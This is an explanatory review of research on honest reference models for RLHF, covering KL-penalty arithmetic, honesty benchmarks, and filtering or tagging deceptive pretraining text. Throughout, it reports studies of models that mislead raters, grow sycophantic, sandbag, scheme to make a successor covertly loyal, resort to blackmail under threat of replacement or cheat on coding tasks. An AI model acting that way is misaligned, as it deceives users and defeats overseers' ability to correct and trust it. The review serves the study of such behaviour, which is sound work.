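# Building Honest Reference Models through Pretraining Data and Label-Free Elicitation

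## What is an honest reference model, and why build one without human labels?

An honest reference model is a language model whose answers match its beliefs, and which developers hold fixed as a point of comparison while they train a second model. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. To turn one into an assistant, developers commonly reward it for answers that people like and subtract a penalty when its answers drift too far from those of a fixed copy, the reference model. The penalty applies whether the drift is away from a good habit or a bad one. Staying close to a mostly honest reference therefore means staying mostly honest, but if the reference deceives a tenth of the time, later training can reinforce that deception.

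Researchers are pursuing several ways to make the reference model honest without paying people to label answers as honest or dishonest. The case for doing so depends partly on how training works and partly on what human raters reward.

### From raw text to a reference model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus. This task doesn't reward truth as such, so a model that predicts well will continue a physics textbook with accurate physics and a phishing email with lies. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, more carefully chosen corpus and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), people's preferences between answers, or rewards for success.

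Pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens and midtraining about 1.9 trillion for the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an openly documented release from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The developers say the model gained most of its knowledge in pretraining. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes midtraining as a computational middle ground between the stages before and after it, so trying out data changes there takes fairly little compute.

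Developers use the reference model during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model writes answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers often choose the model produced by supervised fine-tuning as the reference. In that case, the reference keeps the honesty learned in pretraining only if it lasts through fine-tuning on demonstrations.

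### What the KL penalty does

For a given prompt, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is one complete answer, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives it, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The reward r(y) is a single number, and E[r(y)] is its average over answers drawn from π. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The positive number β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

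This problem has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write as

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Dropping the constant gives the usual short form, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

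*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a brief derivation. It writes the objective as a sum over answers, adds a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. That leaves log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and exponentiating both sides gives the solution. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

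Suppose the reference answers a question honestly 90% of the time and dishonestly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the dishonest answer and 0 for the honest one. At β = 1, the honest answer gets a weight of 0.9·exp(0) = 0.9 and the dishonest one 0.1·exp(1) ≈ 0.27, so the trained model is honest about 0.9/1.17, or 77%, of the time. At β = 0.25, the dishonest answer's weight rises to 0.1·exp(4) ≈ 5.46, and honesty falls to 0.9/6.36, or about 14%. The only difference between the two cases is β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference. At β = 0.25, the trained model gets an average reward of about 0.86 and loses 0.40 to the penalty, for a net 0.46, while a model that stayed at the reference would net 0.10.

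The same arithmetic shows what a better reference would buy. The odds of an honest answer after training equal the reference's odds multiplied by exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap in favour of dishonesty. With Δ = 1, the trained model is honest this often:

| Reference honest | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 55% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 64% | 0.4% |
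| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% | 4% |

At β = 0.25, replacing a 90% honest reference with a 99.9% honest one turns a model that mostly lies into one that rarely does. At β = 0.1, even the better reference is nearly useless. An honest reference helps only when the penalty is strong enough relative to the reward gap, and a gap of 4 at β = 1 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 0.25.

Other analyses find the same limit. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which concerns training on automatically checked answers, the penalty bounds how far a model moves from the reference, but not in which direction. This bound keeps exploitation of the checker rare only if the reference rarely exploits it and the model stays close to the reference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty weight β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the base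 model.

The penalty can also weaken without anyone lowering β. One variant of the method periodically replaces the reference with the current model, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that k such stages should have the same optimum as one run at β/k. Four stages at β = 1 would take the example above from 77% to 14%. In that paper's experiments, though, the resets produced better results on the true objective than a single stage did, which the formula doesn't predict. The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, and real runs stop short of that.

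The strongest theoretical support for working on the reference comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false. The paper shows that the change in how often a model does some unwanted thing contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is how often the reference already does it. If the reference is nearly certain of its answer whatever the user thinks, that factor is close to zero, so moderate optimisation amplifies sycophancy very little. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.)

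### Honesty, truthfulness and knowledge

Honesty means saying what one believes, while truthfulness means saying what is true, which also requires knowledge. A model that has learned an outdated population figure and reports it is honest but mistaken. It would be dishonest if it had learned the right figure and gave the outdated one to please a user. The answer is the same in both cases, so checking it against an almanac can't show whether the model was honest.

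*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this difference. It defines lying as making a statement that contradicts one's own belief, with the intent that someone accept it, and inaccuracy as believing something false. Each of its 1,500 examples has a factual proposition and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. The researchers also ask the model about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contradictory statement under pressure counts as a lie. Evasive answers go in a separate category. This measure of belief is a behavioural proxy and requires no view about a model's inner life.

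No model in their reported results was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Developers have since replaced these early-2025 models, so the levels are dated. The correlations also describe finished assistants that were post-trained in different ways, so they cannot show what pretraining alone does to honesty. Still, the result weakens the hope that models become honest just by learning more. The difference between accuracy and honesty also limits the project, because even a perfectly honest reference model would pass on its mistaken beliefs.

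### What human labels reward

One difficulty with having people mark which of a model's answers are honest is that the label depends on something they can't see. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) collected candidate lies by comparing models' answers under pressure with their neutral answers. When a stronger model reviewed the cases with full information about the truth, about 25% of the labels changed. A person who sees only a single answer, and not what the model says elsewhere, has much less information.

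In practice, most raters are asked which answer they prefer, not which is honest, and they may prefer a false one. A rater may like an answer because it sounds supportive, or may share the user's misconception and mark the correction as wrong. Shapira and colleagues measured how much of this bias carries over into reward models. They took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average, so for those questions the reward gap described in the worked example favours the false answer.

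The best-known experiment on where this leads is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a second model of that size to write programs. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The 35 people judging answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students judging programs had ten. Approval rose and correctness barely moved. What did change was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right:

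| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

This result, which many papers have cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, went through the code and found that on the question task the reward model was never given the passage. The model being trained was given only a short fragment, which in 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer. Neither model could learn to prefer the correct answer, so there was little left to learn except persuasion. When they supplied the full passages, used a newer model that could fit them and made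 some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes the original team's reply that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. This is true of some rating work, but it means the experiment tests what happens when graders cannot check the answer, and the size of the effect is weak evidence about RLHF with competent graders.

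*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that reward can separate a model's statements from its beliefs. It studies a shopping assistant that has more information about the products than the customer does, and whose RLHF training rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, training raised the rate at which it claimed the product had the feature from 20.9% to 84.5%. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Its beliefs, measured by the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, changed far less. In MASK's terms, training mostly reduced honesty. These increases are probably near the high end of the range for RLHF, because the models were small and a customer's immediate satisfaction is a cruder target than a trained rater's judgement.

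Post-training can reduce deception in some tasks and increase it in others. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Deception fell by as much as 70% in a nutrition dialogue and 24% in a charity dialogue, where cooperation helped with the task. In a housing dialogue, where deceiving the other party helped, deception rose by 32% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 235% in the 70-billion-parameter model. If that pattern holds generally, an honest reference model matters most for tasks where dishonesty helps.

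Some questions are also too hard for raters to answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that models learn to imitate the mistakes a person would make, and expect the problem to grow as tasks get harder. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) give a small demonstration in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Five annotators tried to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which language models are far better than people. The annotators were right 60% of the time. Training on labels drawn from the model itself, by a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), led to 80% accuracy, as good as training on the correct answers. The human labels were logically consistent with one another, so the labels alone didn't reveal the errors.

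### The alternatives, and how label-free they are

Filtering removes deceptive text from the training data before the model can learn to imitate it. Text is deceptive if it was written to make a reader believe something its author thinks is false. Conditional training keeps such text but marks documents with a quality tag, and the model later generates text conditioned on the desired tag. Epistemic contextualization rewrites the data so that each record is either a direct observation or a statement attributed to a named source, which lets a model learn that a claim was made without learning that it is true. Label-free elicitation starts from an existing model and uses consistency to find its judgements. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for this consistency in the model's internal activations, while ICM looks for sets of labels that support one another.

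All of these methods are label-free only to a degree. For a filter or tagger, someone has to define deception and train or prompt a classifier to detect it. For ICM, people wrote the task description and the rule that two different answers cannot both be true. CCS finds a direction that separates claims from their negations but doesn't reveal which end is "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose the orientation that scored better against the correct answers in their tests.

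These methods replace a person's verdict on each of the model's answers with a few general rules that people set beforehand. This is an advantage when the answers are too hard to check and the rules are easy to state. But one bad rule affects the whole corpus, and the rules can be hard to state. Whoever writes a filter's instructions has to decide, for instance, whether a novel with a lying narrator counts as deceptive text.

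## Does filtering out deceptive text make a model honest?

Nobody knows yet, because no published pretraining run appears to have removed deceptive text specifically and then measured the model's honesty. The closest experiments removed writing about AI, or harmful text in general, and tested for good behaviour more broadly. They suggest that filtering helps a little and that adding good examples helps more, although the added examples may help only on questions that resemble them. Anyone who wanted to run the missing experiment would first have to decide what to remove, and that is difficult.

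### Which text is deceptive?

A novel with a lying narrator is not deceptive text, because the novelist isn't trying to make anyone believe the narrator. The same test of the author's intent applies to other kinds of writing, and a filter could easily get many of them wrong:

| Text | Is what it says false? | Does the author think it false? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller's review of their own product, posted as a customer's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
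| An airline notice listing only true facts, chosen to hide a fault | No | No | Yes |
| An old textbook with a mistaken figure | Yes | No | No |
| A novel with a lying narrator | Yes | Yes | No |
| A satirical news story | Yes | Yes | No, though it fools some readers |
| A trial report that quotes the defendant's lie | Only the quotation | Perhaps | No |
| A consumer guide to investment fraud | No | No | No |
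| A research paper on AI systems that deceive their overseers | No | No | No |

A filter that removed false statements would delete the textbook, the novel and the satire, and keep the airline's notice. A filter that removed text about lying would delete the trial report, the fraud guide and the research paper. It would probably keep the fake review, since people who write fake reviews don't admit it in the review.

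Text can also lose its context. Developers usually cut long documents into pieces for training, and a piece from the middle of a trial transcript may include the defendant's lie but not the verdict. Satire copied to another site loses the masthead that marked it as a joke.

The larger difficulty is that the definition depends on what the author believed, which the page seldom reveals. "This cream cured my eczema" is a lie if it was written by a paid reviewer who never used the cream, but honest if it was written by a patient who used it and believes it worked. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell these apart. It can only learn which kinds of page tend to be dishonest. That works for phishing emails, because the genre itself indicates an intent to deceive. It works much less well for advertising, politics and company statements. For example, a press release that wrongly denies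 a product fault may look like an honest mistake until internal emails show that the company knew about the fault.

Researchers have trouble identifying deception even when the author is a language model they can question. MASK, an honesty benchmark, labels a model's statement by checking it against the answer the model gives when asked neutrally. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared these labels with the verdicts of a grader model that read each full transcript. Agreement was low, and the grader often found lies in transcripts that MASK had labelled honest. One reason is that MASK checks only one statement per transcript, so it can miss lies about other things. A web page provides less evidence, because researchers can't ask its author the same question again in neutral terms.

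The effect of training on false text may also depend on what the model itself believes. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport into five levels of wrongness, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 27-billion-parameter model on each level. They then asked the copies unrelated questions to test for misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers and users want. The share of misaligned replies was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics and over 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics. The trained models gave wrong answers to open questions but still put more probability on the right answers in multiple-choice questions, so they had learned to say things they didn't believe.

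In a second experiment, the researchers changed one fact at a time. They generated the training answers in two ways, either telling a model to assert a false outcome of a news event or describing to it a world in which that outcome had happened. Answers generated the second way caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the model came to treat the claim as true. A content filter would not have helped, because Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, although it flagged most of the openly harmful advice used for comparison.

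In these runs the model learned to give the false answers itself. The result may not carry over to pretraining, where a model learns to predict what other people wrote and, early on, has hardly any beliefs to contradict. If it does carry over, an author's sincerity offers little protection, because a sincere essay arguing that the Earth is flat would have much the same effect as a cynical one on a model that has already learned the Earth is round.

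### What a filter removes and what it leaves

Suppose someone builds a reasonable classifier anyway. It catches 90% of deceptive documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and they use it to filter a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 1% of which are deceptive.

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
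| Kept | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |

The filter works well in that it cuts the deceptive share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.1%. But only about 15% of the 58,500 documents it removes are deceptive.

In general, the deceptive share of what a filter removes is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of the corpus that is deceptive, t is the share of deceptive documents the filter catches, and f is the share of other documents it wrongly flags. If f falls from 5% to 1%, the deceptive share of the removed documents rises from 15% to 48%. If f stays at 5% and only 0.1% of the corpus is deceptive, the share falls below 2%. Nobody can measure p very well for web text, since that would take the same knowledge of authors' beliefs that the filter lacks.

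Losing 5% of the good text would matter little if the losses were random, but they probably wouldn't be, because a classifier for deception is most likely to make mistakes on honest text about deception. If 40,000 of the documents are texts such as fraud guides, trial reports and fact-checks, the filter could delete all of them and still wrongly flag only about 4% of the honest text, which is within its stated error rate.

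The 1,000 deceptive documents that survive are likely to be the ones that read most like honest writing. The same filter would leave about 15 billion tokens of deceptive text in a corpus the size of K2-Horizon's, which has 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, if deceptive documents are of average length. A model could learn a lot about lying from that much text.

### Filtering writing about AI

The most informative filtering experiment for this question is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which removed writing about AI systems, most of it sincere, rather than deceptive text. The experiment tested an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. Pretraining data contains many accounts of AIs that lie, scheme and seize power, and a model trained on them may predict the same behavior when it has to continue a text as "an AI assistant".

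Stories about lying AIs could make a model dishonest by a different route from imitating liars. They bear directly on how an AI assistant answers questions, even though the writers deceive nobody. A phishing email teaches a model how phishers write, but may teach it little about how an assistant answers.

The researchers filtered the data with a list of keywords. They removed any document that contained a listed name of an AI company or safety organisation, a listed technical term such as "RLHF", or a listed fictional machine such as HAL 9000. They also removed any document that mentioned an intelligent non-human entity, such as a robot, along with a negative word such as "deceives" or "dangerous". To test the list, they labelled 529 documents by hand. They wanted it to flag all 230 that showed misaligned AI, or some other intelligence in conflict with humans, while removing less than 10%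 of the training data. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and they replaced what they removed by repeating some of the remaining text.

They deliberately accepted false alarms to miss as little as possible. The deleted documents include a news report of a public meeting on military ethics and a podcast transcript, largely an advertisement for a networking course, in which the guest speculates about war between humans and an equally intelligent species. But a phishing email that didn't mention AI would have passed the filter.

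The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The unfiltered model was trained on the ordinary data, and the filtered model on what remained after the blocklist was applied. Two more models were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's documents showed AIs taking misaligned actions, and the other's showed AIs behaving well under temptation, often after considering the bad option and explaining why they rejected it. Other language models wrote these documents, nearly 15 million in all, as mock research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and stories.

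The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They cover deception, sycophancy, power-seeking, resistance to having one's goals changed, and sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the current model's values while making it look compliant to evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. The synthetic documents matched the scenarios in 2,671 questions, which were drawn from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and served as held-out questions, since the team wrote no documents for them.

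The percentages below show how often each model chose the misaligned option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. A fifth model was trained on both the filtered data and the aligned documents. The last two columns show results for the same models after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base, article questions | Base, held-out questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
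|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned documents | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned documents | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, plus aligned documents | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

Among the base models, filtering cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the held-out ones. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, without removing any text, cut them to 9% and 6%. Documents about misaligned AI had a smaller effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the article questions, which they matched, and left the held-out rate at 40%.

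A model answering at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% doesn't necessarily show a strong tendency to misbehave. Some of it may come from a small model being unable to follow the question. The filtered model did better than both chance and the unfiltered model, so the filter had some effect. It may have removed bad examples that the unfiltered model was copying, or it may have left the model knowing so little about AI that the prompt "you are an artificial intelligence" carried few associations, good or bad.

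A personality test in the same paper partly supports ignorance as the explanation. The filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one on undesirable traits such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and the researchers suspect that its poor grasp of what an AI system is made its answers more random. If so, the filter did not improve the model's character in general. The blocklist also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from removing accounts of deception.

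Filtering did little harm to the model's capabilities. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% across seven capability benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. The model with added aligned documents averaged 45%, but the team did only one training run per condition, so differences of this size may be noise.

The formula for the KL penalty gives a rough estimate of how much protection these rates would provide in a reference model. The odds of an aligned choice are about 1.2 to 1 for the unfiltered base model, 2.2 to 1 for the filtered model, and 9.9 to 1 for the model with aligned documents. Filtering multiplies the odds by about 1.8, enough to cancel a reward advantage of 0.6β for the misaligned answer. Adding aligned documents multiplies them by about 8, which cancels about 2.1β. At β = 0.25, those are reward gaps of 0.15 and 0.52, compared with a gap of 1 in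 the previous section's worked example. These figures are only approximate because the formula applies to one prompt at a time, while the rates are averages over thousands. Still, they suggest that this kind of filtering would protect against weak pressure at best.

### What survives post-training

Every model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10 on the article questions, depending on the system prompt (the instruction that comes before the conversation). On the held-out questions, it fell from 18 points to between 5 and 13.

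Adding aligned documents held up better. With the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with them stayed at 9% on the article questions. Also filtering the data made little difference. The filtered version scored 7% with that prompt. With no prompt about the model's role, it scored 16%, compared with 13% for the unfiltered version.

The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was the worst of the base models, but after post-training it surprisingly did better than the unfiltered baseline, scoring 21% against 34% (lower is better). It also did better than the filtered model, whose training data contained almost nothing about AIs lying and scheming, on both sets of questions and with all four system prompts.

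Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to identify and suppress. That would be a problem for filtering, which removes the material that later training would have to recognise. But timing seems to matter a great deal. When the team added misaligned documents only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, the post-trained models scored 42–43% with the same prompt, clearly worse than the baseline. The model exposed early also showed a sharp drop in misalignment at the start of midtraining, before any post-training, even though the proportion of misaligned documents in its data had not changed. The researchers have no explanation for this. Each condition was run only once, so I would treat these surprising results as a reason to repeat the experiment and not yet as a finding about how models learn.

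None of the data changes protected the models against bad fine-tuning. The team trained the four main models further on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice. All of them became broadly misaligned, and no version was reliably better than the others. Good pretraining therefore can't replace a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state during later training.

### How far the effect reaches

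The held-out questions in that experiment were not very far out of distribution. The same model wrote them in the same two-option format and about the same kinds of dilemma, and the midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice. The researchers also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did much worse than the documents modelled on the test scenarios, and the paper acknowledges that those documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test.

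In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined the same question with a larger model and more realistic tests. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, that had finished standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from the earlier study, about 340 million tokens, and a second on the same number of misaligned documents. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

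On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between the models were smaller than in the earlier study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

On seven tests of conversation, the order mostly disappeared. The copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five. The aligned copy did better on a test of whether a model threatened with replacement would resort to blackmail, while the misaligned copy did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither kind of document. On tests of the models as agents, which included secret rule-breaking and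 cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

Of the five ties, the most important for honesty is on a test that uses real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Researchers picked these conversations because they reliably draw deceptive replies. The model writes the next reply, and a second model checks the first model's reasoning for signs of deception. This comes closer to measuring honesty than asking a model to choose between two options, and the kind of document made little difference to the result.

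OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document may have helped because either kind makes the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which gives reinforcement learning something to act on. This resembles the explanation for the earlier study's surprising result, and neither team has tested it directly. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the documents may have taught the models to recognise tests. The first concern seems less serious, because about 500 million tokens of aligned documents, added at the very end, had been enough to bring the smaller base model's misaligned choices below 1%.

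The documents may also have come too late. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents, in which an AI character judged the text against a written set of principles. When the comments appeared throughout pretraining, the finished model made risky choices about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinarily trained model in moral dilemmas it had not trained on. When they appeared only in midtraining, there was no such improvement. The early comments had this effect only when followed by post-training data written in the same character's voice.

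The same study includes a filtered model, which is the closest thing to a test of whether filtering makes a model honest. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers kept the model from learning from the most harmful 5.5% of tokens. They then ranked 16 values for each model based on its choices in dilemmas, such as one in which an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report or hide them. The models with comments throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice at the top, while all the others, including the filtered one, favoured learning and creativity. Removing harmful text did not by itself make truthfulness a priority, but harmful and deceptive text overlap only partly, since a racist rant may be sincere and a fake toaster review may do little harm.

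The three studies are reasonably consistent if documents added late in training mostly teach a model how to answer questions like the ones they contain, while broader changes have to start earlier. This is only a guess, since the experiments used different models, data and tests. If it is right, it would be a reason not to test honesty interventions in midtraining alone, even though that takes less compute.

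A separate problem is that people can deliberately design training data to evade filters. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Passing a filter therefore doesn't prove that text is safe to train on.

### What nobody has tested

Researchers have filtered pretraining data for toxic text and dangerous knowledge, sometimes token by token, but I found no training run that filtered for deception and measured honesty. Two papers on false text in training data study what a model believes, so their designs can't show whether cleaner data would make it say what it believes. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continues a model's pretraining on text in which a set share of the facts, from 10% to 100%, is false, and tracks whether the model comes to prefer the false version.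 *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) traces how false statements affect a model's factual answers and the decisions that depend on them.

Other studies do measure honesty, but they intervene after pretraining. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) runs MASK on models fine-tuned on misaligned examples. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) looks for cases where a finished model under pressure contradicts something it reliably says in a neutral setting, and trains it to give the neutral answer in both settings. This treats the behaviour directly but doesn't establish where it came from.

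The filtering studies also have not tested the use that matters most for a reference model, which is keeping a second model honest through a KL penalty when the reward favours lying. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and DPO normally keeps a model close to its fine-tuned version, not to the base model. So we don't know whether a filtered base model would work as the fixed reference for that penalty.

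A direct test would need at least three models that differ only in their data: one trained on everything, one on what remains after a deception filter, and one on a corpus that has lost the same number of documents at random. The third is needed because removing 6% of a corpus changes a model somewhat, whatever those documents contain. A fourth model could train on a corpus that keeps the lies but loses the honest writing about deception, such as fraud guides and novels. Comparing it with the filtered model would show whether the filter's effect comes from removing the lies or from removing the honest writing along with them.

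Each model would then have to answer the same questions when asked neutrally and under pressure, as in MASK. Base models are poor at following instructions, but they can continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, which is one of MASK's six kinds of pressure listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). The questions would have to be easy, because a model can't lie about something it has never learned, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models got only about 10% right on PopQA, a test of factual recall.

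The main obstacle is the lack of a classifier that can tell whether the author of a page believed what they wrote. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000, including post-training, so four would cost roughly $140,000. Scoring the documents is also feasible, since Minder and colleagues ran a harmfulness classifier over about 500 million documents.

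## Can tagging text for truthfulness do better than deleting it?

The one clear advantage of tagging over deleting is that the model still learns from text its developers don't want it to imitate. In experiments on offensive language, private information and coding style, tagging reduced unwanted output about as much as deleting did, and usually preserved more of the model's ability. Nobody appears to have pretrained a model with tags for truth and measured its honesty. Such tags would be only as accurate as whatever assigned them, and the finished model would still have a mode for writing falsehoods.

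### How conditional training works

Conditional training needs a scorer, which can be any program that rates text quality with a number. Developers split each document into segments, usually sentences, and score each one. They put a "good" tag before each segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. On a page selling a skin cream, "contains 1% hydrocortisone" might get a "good" tag and "cures eczema for life in two days" a "bad" one. The model then trains on all the text in the ordinary way, with the tags as two extra tokens. To generate text, developers give the trained model the "good" tag first.

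The model learns which kinds of sentence tend to follow each tag without being told what the tags mean, so they could just as well be "red" and "blue".

If the scorer and threshold are the same, a filtered model and a tagged model writing after "good" both learn to reproduce the text that passed. With unlimited data and perfect learning, they would write the same things. Any practical advantage of tagging has to come from what the model learns from the text that filtering would delete, including facts, vocabulary and what bad text looks like.

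The previous section's imaginary filter deleted 49,500 honest documents along with 9,000 deceptive ones. Tagging would keep them all, so the model could still learn how investment fraud works from a wrongly flagged guide. But it would learn to write like that guide only after the "bad" tag. The 1,000 deceptive documents that the filter missed would carry the "good" tag.

### The original experiment

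The method's best-known test is by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They compared ordinary pretraining, which ignores the scores, with five ways of using them:

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Kept, with a "bad" tag | Among the best trade-offs between clean output and ability on all three tasks |
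| Filtering | Whole documents dropped, the rest repeated | Best or second-best at reducing unwanted text, but the largest loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Model trained to make it less probable | Large reduction in offensive text, slight on the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Counts for less in training | Slight reduction, clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, with weights adjusted token by token | Much the same |

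The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, scored by a neural classifier of toxic comments; avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, scored by a detector of personal details; and writing Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide, scored by an automatic style checker. The models were very small even for the time, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training data.

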